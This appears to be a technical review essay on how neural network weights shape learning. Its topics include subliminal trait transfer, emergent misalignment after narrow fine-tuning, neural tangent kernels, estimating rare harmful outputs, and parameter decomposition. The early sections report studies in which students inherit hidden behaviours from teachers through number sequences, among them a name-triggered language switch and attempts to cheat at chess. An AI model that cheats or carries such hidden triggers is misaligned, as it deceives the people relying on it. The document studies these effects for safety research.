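*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Cloud and colleagues' experiments, a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. But these models differ in both their weights and the functions they compute, so we can't tell from this result which difference matters. A cleaner test would use students that compute exactly the same function with rescaled weights, as in the example with u, v₁ and v₂.

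Experiments on low-rank adaptation (LoRA) come closer to such a test. LoRA freezes the original weights and adds to each weight matrix a product BA of two much smaller matrices, whose rank limits how the matrix can change. Because B normally starts at zero, a student trained with LoRA and one trained by full fine-tuning begin with the same function. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, trained both kinds of student on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher. The fully fine-tuned student named cats as its favourite animal 3% of the time, and a student with rank-1 LoRA did so 87% of the time. The starting function and the data were the same, so the difference came from how training could change the weights. (They chose the learning rate separately for each method to give the strongest transfer, which makes the comparison fairer to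 full fine-tuning.)

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that transfer peaks at an intermediate LoRA rank and disappears with full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues traced the peak to using the same learning rate for every rank. When they tuned the learning rate at each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. With 500,000 sequences, transfer was strong at every rank they tested and under full fine-tuning. Penalties on the weights also strengthened transfer, so a penalty that limits how far the weights move can increase an unintended change in behaviour.

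Nief and colleagues' results on context hold up better. They fine-tuned a Qwen student on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, using a system prompt that identified the student as ChatGPT. At LoRA rank 8, the student named wolves in 97.9% of answers under the same prompt, but in 13.0% with no prompt and 0.9% with Qwen's usual prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%. Anyone who tested the student only with the usual prompt would have missed the increase.

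*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains the effect through activations, the values that a network's units pass on. The system prompt shifts the teacher's activations in roughly one direction, and the student learns to shift its own in nearly the same direction. Undoing the student's shift removed over half of the acquired preference. Since different models represent concepts along different directions, this would also explain why transfer between them is weak. Blank and colleagues found no transfer with plain SGD, but Feng and colleagues obtained it with 100,000 distinct examples and a much larger learning rate.

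Models can transfer more to each other than a single direction explains. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated prompts. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for the best linear formula. Adding one optimised vector to the original model's activations explained 39% on inputs within the training range but only 11% outside it, where the student reached 29%. The transfer required training the student on the teacher's probabilities for many possible next words. Training only on the words the teacher produced gave 0%.

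In other experiments in the same paper, students trained only on number sequences acquired more worrying behaviour. One teacher had learned to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name but not a man's. Its student answered in French to 23.5% of prompts containing a woman's name and to none containing a man's. Students of a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model.

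But transfer is far from universal. Van der Weijden and colleagues found almost no transfer in Ministral 8B. They also found that Qwen students became less likely to name elephants, dogs and tigers after training on numbers from teachers that favoured those animals.

### Why fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it behave badly on unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. A model that gave bad advice only about medicine would fit the medical examples just as well, so we need to explain why training tends to produce broad misbehaviour instead.

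Turner, Soligo and colleagues explain this by arguing that the broad solution fits the data with a smaller change to the weights and is more stable than the narrow one. They were able to obtain a narrow solution by adding a penalty on KL divergence from the original model. But *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) notes that misalignment spread again after very little training without the penalty.

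The size of a weight change depends on how the starting network encodes its function. Suppose we train the earlier network f(x) = u(v₁x₁ + v₂x₂) to raise its output on (0, 1) by a small amount ε. A narrow solution leaves the output on (1, 0) unchanged, and a broad one raises it by ε too. The table gives the smallest weight change needed for each solution from three starting settings, all of which compute x₁ + x₂.

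| Starting weights (u, v₁, v₂) | Broad solution | Narrow solution |
|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 10, 10) | 0.10ε | 7.07ε |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0.82ε | 0.82ε |
| (10, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.14ε | 0.10ε |

The broad solution's norm is about 70 times smaller in the first case but larger in the last. This objection weakens the norm explanation less than it weakened sharpness measures, because training starts from one particular setting of the weights and, under lazy training, finds the fitting function that needs the smallest weight change. The norm may well explain what a given model learns, but it doesn't show that bad behaviour in general is a simpler function than bad medical advice.

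Other studies, which do not rely on the norm, support the claim that broad solutions are easier to reach. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for alternative solutions. None of its strong runs fitted the narrow data equally well while staying better aligned elsewhere.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's activations to predict which prompts would get misaligned answers after fine-tuning. They measured how far each test prompt's activations were from the average for the fine-tuning prompts. The greater the distance, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. For the original models' answers, the correlation was only −0.07. Rewriting the training examples in another format, such as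 presenting medical advice as code, cut misalignment by 52.5% on average.

A kernel would predict something similar. The derivative of an output with respect to a last-layer weight is the activation that the weight multiplies, so this layer contributes the dot product of two inputs' activations to K. The outputs for inputs with similar activations should therefore change together. This corresponds only loosely to what Li and colleagues measured, because they used activations from the middle of the network and compared only their directions.

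*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026) found that misalignment spreads more readily to prompts that ask for the same kind of task than to prompts on the same topic. For example, a model trained to give bad medical advice is more likely to give bad financial advice than to write a bad medical summary. The "broad" solution extends beyond the training data, but unevenly, and a single norm cannot describe where it applies.

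Another experiment suggests that the effect is easier to control through activations than through weights. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified directions associated with the model's persona. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning eliminated broad misalignment, while removing them from the weight gradients left it at 26.6%, compared with 26.7% without intervention. But the activation method also prevented the model from learning the narrow task, and the two methods trained different sets of weights, so this is not a direct test of the norm explanation.

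### Tracking the function together with its kernel

A defender of function-space analysis can reply that the function was never enough because we left out its kernel. In the uvx model, adding the kernel solves the problem completely. Let w = uv be the slope, k = u² + v² the kernel at x = 1, and r = w − y the error on an example with x = 1. Then

dw/dt = −kr and dk/dt = −4wr

These equations do not contain u or v, so if we know that two networks start with (w, k) = (1, 2) and (1, 100.01), we can predict their slopes at every later time. The same is true of Woodworth and colleagues' model, where the function gives aᵢ² − bᵢ² and the kernel gives aᵢ² + bᵢ².

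With three weights, f(x) = abcx, the function and kernel are no longer enough to predict how the network will change. The weights (0.5, 1.41, 1.41) and (1, 1.93, 0.52) both give a slope of 1 and a kernel of 5 at x = 1 (the weights are rounded). When we train the two networks towards a slope of 2, the kernel starts to grow at a rate of 17 in the first and 20 in the second. To predict this growth, we also need a² + b² + c². For a product of D weights, we need D numbers in total, which determine the weights except for their signs and order.

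In general, the kernel's rate of change depends on the network's second derivatives, whose rate of change depends on its third derivatives, and so on. Matrix models can have a shorter description. For a product UVᵀ, Woodworth and colleagues showed that the product together with UUᵀ and VVᵀ determines how training will change the product, whereas the product alone does not. Rotating the hidden units changes U and V but none of these three matrices, so we can ignore it. Rescaling still matters because it alters UUᵀ and VVᵀ, even though it leaves the product unchanged.

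Permuting or rotating hidden units without changing the function leaves the neural tangent kernel unchanged, but rescaling them generally does not. So the kernel is unaffected by redundancies in the parameters that make no difference to gradient descent, but depends on those that do. Although the kernel is a function of two inputs, an analyst cannot calculate it from the network's outputs alone. They can measure it by taking a small training step on one input and observing how the output on another changes, but this counts as studying behaviour only if they are allowed to train the network.

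The kernel also depends on the training method. Adam rescales the step for each weight using past gradients, so each term in the sum over weights needs a corresponding factor. As a result, two networks with the same weights but different training histories can respond differently to the same example. In infinitely wide networks trained by plain gradient descent, the kernel is fixed in advance and the analysis takes place in function space. When networks learn features, the kernel changes during training, and tracking it is closer to parameter-space analysis with some of the redundancy removed.

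Using the full kernel also takes a lot of computation and memory. For 50,000 training images and ten outputs, it has 500,000 rows and columns, or 2.5 × 10¹¹ entries, while the Inception network that fitted random labels has only 1.6 million weights. If the kernel changes during training, all those entries need updating.

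## Telling apart networks that give the same outputs

Two networks that give the same outputs in every test may still differ on untested inputs. If they do, examining their weights may help an analyst predict a failure. If the networks compute the same function, the analyst can only learn from the weights how each would respond to being changed.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, studied small networks that each produce one picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running the network on every pixel gives the picture, which therefore shows the network's entire input-output behaviour. Each hidden unit's activations also form a picture, so one can see how the image develops layer by layer.

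One of Kumar and colleagues' networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the pictures they liked and an evolutionary algorithm produced variations on them. The visitors had no set target, but one line of descent eventually led to a skull. The researchers converted the network that drew it into an ordinary layered network that draws the same picture. They then trained the same architecture from new random weights with SGD until it drew an effectively identical skull.

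In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. The SGD network's hidden units show an irregular patchwork, and symmetry appears only at the output.

Kumar and colleagues then varied one weight at a time. In the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth, another made the skull wink, and most changes left a recognisable skull. In the SGD network, every weight they varied distorted the picture in ways that made no sense, and the symmetry almost always broke. They call the SGD network's representation a fractured entangled representation, fractured because separate parts of the network do the same job, and entangled because changing one feature disturbs others.

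A smaller example shows how this could affect later learning. With all weights equal to 1, these two networks both compute the absolute value of x:

f_A(x) = w·(relu(x) + relu(−x))

f_B(x) = w₁·relu(x) + w₂·relu(−x)

Suppose we train both networks on the example x = 1, y = 2, and only w, w₁ and w₂ can change. Network A learns 2|x|, so its output at x = −1 rises to 2. Network B changes only w₁, so its output at x = −1 stays at 1. Sharing a weight helps if the new target is also symmetric. If the target changes only for positive x, network B can learn it without changing its outputs for negative x.

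Kumar and colleagues infer that fractured networks will learn less from new data, because an improvement to one copy of a skill does not carry over to the others. They also expect such networks to be less creative and to generalise worse where training data are sparse. The experiment with single weights supports these predictions only indirectly, since training changes all the weights at once, in a direction that depends on the loss. A more direct test would be to train both skull networks to draw a skull with an open mouth, then compare how long each takes and what else changes in the picture.

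To check whether the SGD network looked disordered only because they had examined single units, Kumar and colleagues used principal component analysis to look for more orderly combinations of units. They also moved the weights in random directions. The SGD network still looked disordered, while the evolved one still varied in meaningful ways.

I find the comparison of training histories a bigger problem.

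Visitors to Picbreeder chose among variations for many generations, so they may have favoured networks whose variations looked good, which is what the experiment measures. SGD only had to match the pixels of one picture. Kumar and colleagues accept that the fixed target may therefore be at fault, rather than SGD. They cite an earlier experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm, given Picbreeder images as fixed targets, produced networks that were more bloated than the originals.

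The most basic objection is that a network's internals do not matter if its outputs are right. This is correct for a network that nobody changes, because two networks with the same function generalise equally well. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such networks as equivalent under observation but not under intervention. Their internal differences matter once someone fine-tunes, prunes or edits them. Otherwise, internals can only affect generalisation during training, by influencing which function the network learns from limited data.

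Kumar and colleagues' evidence from language models differs in that it comes from the models' outputs. GPT-3 correctly added up 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in three trials out of three, but failed every time with 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. GPT-4 no longer made this mistake. The failure may well reflect separate circuits for counting different things, but it can be found without examining the weights.

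### Loss barriers between strategies

The work on underspecification showed that networks that agree on ordinary test data can still fail in different ways elsewhere. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* that the weights can reveal such differences without any unusual inputs. They used the BERT runs of McCoy and colleagues, which scored almost the same on MNLI but very differently on sentence pairs designed to expose shortcuts.

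Juneja and colleagues took the five runs that relied least on shared words and the five that relied on them most. They interpolated linearly between the weights of pairs of runs and measured the loss on ordinary MNLI data along each path. The loss barriers were low between runs from the same group and high between runs from different groups.

All the runs were grouped by convexity gap, which is the highest barrier on any segment of the line between two runs. If the loss along a line is 1.0, 0.4, 0.8, 0.4 and 1.0, the ordinary barrier is zero because the loss never exceeds its value at the ends. The convexity gap is 0.4 because the loss rises from 0.4 to 0.8 in the middle. The runs fell into two clusters. Those in the larger cluster tended to use shortcuts based on sentence structure, and those in the smaller one treated a sentence as an unordered set of words. A run's position relative to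 the clusters predicted its accuracy on the shortcut test much better than sharpness did.

Similar clusters appeared among classifiers that detect duplicate questions and classifiers that judge grammar. With more training on the duplicate-question task, runs near the edge of a cluster sometimes drifted into the larger cluster, while runs near the centre settled more firmly in their own. Barriers early in training might therefore help predict the final strategy.

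These results call for caution because the clusters also differed in their performance on ordinary data, so the outputs already contained some of the information that distinguishes them. Plain distance between the weights behaved much like the convexity gap, so the barriers may not be essential. Learning which strategy each cluster uses still requires a diagnostic test.

A barrier between two networks may also arise only because their hidden units are in a different order, as the work on permutation alignment showed. This is less likely to explain Juneja and colleagues' results, because all their runs started from the same pretrained weights and probably kept the same order. The method is therefore better suited to comparing fine-tuned copies of one model than to comparing models trained from scratch.

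### Behaviour too rare to sample

If a model gives some harmful output with probability p, then n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 10⁻⁹, a million tests have only a 0.1% chance of producing the output. A million tests without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the rate is below about three in a million, which allows up to about 3,000 failures a day for a model that answers a billion questions daily.

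In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), Wu and Hilton of the Alignment Research Center compared ways to estimate how often small transformers produce rare outputs. One method was importance sampling, which they applied to inputs, whereas Scherlis and Belrose applied it to weights. If inputs that trigger the rare output are made 10,000 times as likely to be sampled, each success is counted as 1/10,000 to correct for this.

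The other approach estimates the probability from the model's activations, without having to find a triggering input. Suppose the output occurs only when two internal conditions hold together, and each holds on one input in 10,000. In 100,000 random inputs, each condition holds about ten times, but we will probably never see both at once. If the conditions are independent, we can still estimate the joint probability as 10⁻⁸.

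Quadratic logit decomposition works in a similar way. It runs the model on random inputs, splits each final activation vector into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part, so 10,000 runs give 100 million combinations. The model's last weight matrix determines which of them would produce the target output.

Wu and Hilton's results for two small models, averaged over eight kinds of input, favour searching over inputs. A lower error is better:

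| Method | Error, one model | Error, another model |
|---|---|---|
| The same guess for every output | 6.47 | 6.87 |
| Quadratic logit decomposition | 3.82 | 4.94 |
| Importance sampling, guided by gradients | 2.22 | 3.23 |
| Importance sampling, by a random walk through inputs | 3.29 | 3.16 |

Studying a network's activations might reveal behaviour that searching over inputs would miss. For example, a network could misbehave only when a 128-bit cryptographic hash of its input matches a stored value. No practical search would find a matching input. But an analyst who understood the circuit could estimate the probability of a match without finding one, by treating the 128 bits as independent coin flips. The estimate would be 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹.

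*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports problems with both approaches. For the rarest outputs, search often finds no triggering input, so its estimate is zero. Activation-based methods make the parts uncorrelated but not necessarily independent, and language models have occasional extreme activations. In practice, these methods mostly overestimate the probability of rare events. In the example with two conditions, the estimate would be 10⁻⁸ even if the conditions could never both hold.

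The same paper proposes breaking a rare event into a series of more common steps. The method scores each case by how close it comes to the target output, then estimates the chance of reaching each score level from the level below. If the chance is one in ten at each of nine levels, the overall probability is 10⁻⁹, and a few thousand samples per level may be enough to estimate it.

### Writing the weights as a sum of components

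Estimates like these would be easier if we knew which parts of a network do what. Parameter decomposition tries to find such parts by writing the weights θ as a sum of components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

There are infinitely many ways to do this, so the methods look for a set of components from which the network needs only a few for any one input.

A standard toy model has five inputs, most of them usually zero, and squeezes them through two hidden dimensions before reconstructing them:

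x̂ = relu(WᵀWx + b)

If only the third input is active, only the third column of W affects the output. The natural components are therefore five matrices, each keeping one column of W and setting the rest to zero. Singular value decomposition, the usual way to split a matrix, gives at most two components because W has rank two.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each component starts out as large as the whole network, and training repeats these steps:

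1. Add up all the components and penalise any difference from the original weights.
2. For each input, use gradients to estimate how much each component contributes to the output.
3. Run the network with only the top contributors, and penalise any difference from the original output.
4. Penalise those components for having a high rank. (A rank-one matrix reads a single direction in its input and writes a single direction in its output.)

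The method recovered the directions of the five columns almost exactly, but their magnitudes were about 11% too small. In a network that computes x + relu(x) for 100 inputs with only 50 shared hidden units, it found one component per input, though some components also partly performed a second task. Each component takes as much memory as the whole network, and the method works only with a well-chosen number of active components.

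*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) addressed these problems by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. A small trained network predicts the causal importance g of each subcomponent on each input, from 0 to 1. The method then multiplies the subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, so a subcomponent with g = 1 is unchanged, while one with g = 0 can be scaled by anything from 0 to 1. Training penalises both changes in the output and high values of g, so a subcomponent gets a low g only if weakening it barely changes the output on that input.

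Without the random strengths, we could invent a separate component for each training input that reproduces the right output when all the others are off. These components would form a lookup table, and we would learn nothing from it about how the network works. The random strengths turn some of the other components partly on, which would ruin the lookup table's outputs, so the training penalty rules it out.

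On the five-input toy model, the stochastic method recovered the directions and sizes of the columns to within 1%. It also succeeded on deeper toy networks where the attribution-based method had struggled. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) extended it to small transformers. The same paper describes an alternative by Chrisman and colleagues that decomposes the gradients for individual examples instead of the weights.

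### Decomposing language models

Random strengths rarely include the combinations that change the output most. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds an adversary that searches for them. It also penalises subcomponents that are important on many inputs, which encourages the method to separate unrelated computations.

Decomposing a four-layer language model with 67 million weights left about 10,000 subcomponents in use, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each position in a text. The table shows how well the decomposed model predicts held-out text. The last column gives the share of the original training needed to reach the same loss.

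| Subcomponents used | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All, at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Many subcomponents had a recognisable role. One pair made several attention heads attend to the preceding word, a behaviour that no single head accounted for. Bushnaq and colleagues also edited one subcomponent by hand so that the model completed emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but LoRA fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same result with fewer side effects, even though they had picked a task that suited their method.

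The main weakness is that supposedly unimportant subcomponents can still change the output drastically. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues do not think complete robustness is necessary, because an adversary can add up tiny effects from many parts that hardly matter in normal use, but they do not know how much is enough. According to the discussion of their LessWrong post, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the method may also be unable to separate circuits that are active on every word.

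The post reproduced by the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026) describes parameter decomposition as "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". The results in *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) give reason to doubt this. Cao and colleagues argue that the weights alone allow too many decompositions, so they tie each component to a feature in the model's activations. They also train the components to reproduce their own matrix's output, rather than relying on the output of the whole model.

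They tested both methods on one weight matrix from each of three language models. In one test, they gave a language model four examples that activated a component and one that did not, and asked it to pick the odd one out, which random guessing would get right 20% of the time. In the other, they removed the components most responsible for a chosen feature and measured how specifically the removal affected that feature, compared with removing random components.

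| Model | Odd one out, Cao and colleagues | Odd one out, adversarial method | Edit relative to random, Cao and colleagues | Edit relative to random, adversarial method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 62% | 20% | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 57% | 22% | 6.7 | 0.9 |

The adversarial method did no better than chance on the two larger models, even when Cao and colleagues ignored low importances, as Bushnaq and colleagues recommend. But Cao and colleagues' own method does not require the components to add up to the original weights or to work in arbitrary combinations with one another. Bushnaq and colleagues consider both requirements essential for finding the network's own mechanisms. Components can be easy to interpret and useful for editing without meeting them, so the two groups are partly measuring different kinds of success.

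### Changes of weights that alter the decomposition

Braun and colleagues want a decomposition to depend on the algorithm a network uses rather than on how its weights happen to encode it. Reordering the hidden units isn't a problem, because it reorders every component in the same way and leaves their ranks unchanged. The same is true of rotating a transformer's residual stream.

Rescaling a ReLU unit also leaves the ranks unchanged, and the outputs stay the same for any choice of component strengths, so the original components, suitably rescaled, are still valid. But the attribution-based method penalises a sum of powers of the singular values, with an exponent between 0 and 1, rather than the rank itself. In the uvx model with an exponent of 0.5, this penalty is 2 at (1, 1) and 3.48 at (10, 0.1). Training could therefore produce different components even though the function is the same.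 The stochastic and adversarial methods fix the rank at one and avoid this penalty, though rescaling still affects how heavily they penalise errors in each weight.

Moving a computation between layers can change the result more fundamentally. If one network performs a computation in one layer and another spreads it over two, the attribution-based method may assign the component a higher rank in the second network and tend to avoid it. Braun and colleagues speculate that a version of the local learning coefficient might measure simplicity without depending on how a computation is spread across layers.

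Some changes to a network should alter its decomposition even if they leave its outputs the same. Networks A and B above compute the same function, but A uses the weight w for both positive and negative inputs, while B uses w₁ only for positive inputs and w₂ only for negative ones. A decomposition that was identical for both networks would leave out this difference, which determines how they learn.

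### Several explanations for one network

Even with the weights fixed, a network may have no single correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained small networks on simple Boolean functions so that they could list every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour and that one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match the network's responses to interventions, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

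A network for XOR shows how this can happen. For inputs a and b that are each 0 or 1, let

h₁ = relu(a + b), h₂ = relu(a + b − 1), output = h₁ − 2h₂

We can describe the network as counting the ones and subtracting 2 if both inputs are 1. We can equally describe it as computing OR minus AND, since h₂ is a AND b, and h₁ − h₂ is a OR b. Both descriptions fit every activation and correctly predict what happens if we change h₁ or h₂ by hand.

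Parameter decomposition reduces this freedom by favouring components that are simple and rarely needed, but the result still depends on how one applies these criteria. In the toy network with 100 inputs and 50 hidden units, the attribution-based method split the output matrix into 100 components, about one per input, while the stochastic method found a single component of rank 50. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey think the 100-component split came from a poor choice of how many components to keep active. Their stochastic method also split the matrix into about 100 components when they set the penalty on importance too high, although it then reproduced the outputs less well.

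Some evidence suggests that the adversarial method gives a more stable answer. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. With transcoders, which approximate a layer using many sparse features, the number in use grew roughly in line with the number available. The stable count suggests that the adversarial method is not simply dividing the network as finely as it can, though it does not show that the method finds the same subcomponents each time.

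Having two explanations of a network is a problem only if they predict different effects of changing it, which the two in the XOR example do not. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents that lead their model to close an angle bracket. A set of 14 was enough when all the others were off, but it failed completely when an adversary could turn some of the others back on. The 14 were clearly involved, since removing two of them from the original model cut the probability of the bracket from 55% to 5%, but most of the subcomponents that the prediction depends on were outside the set.
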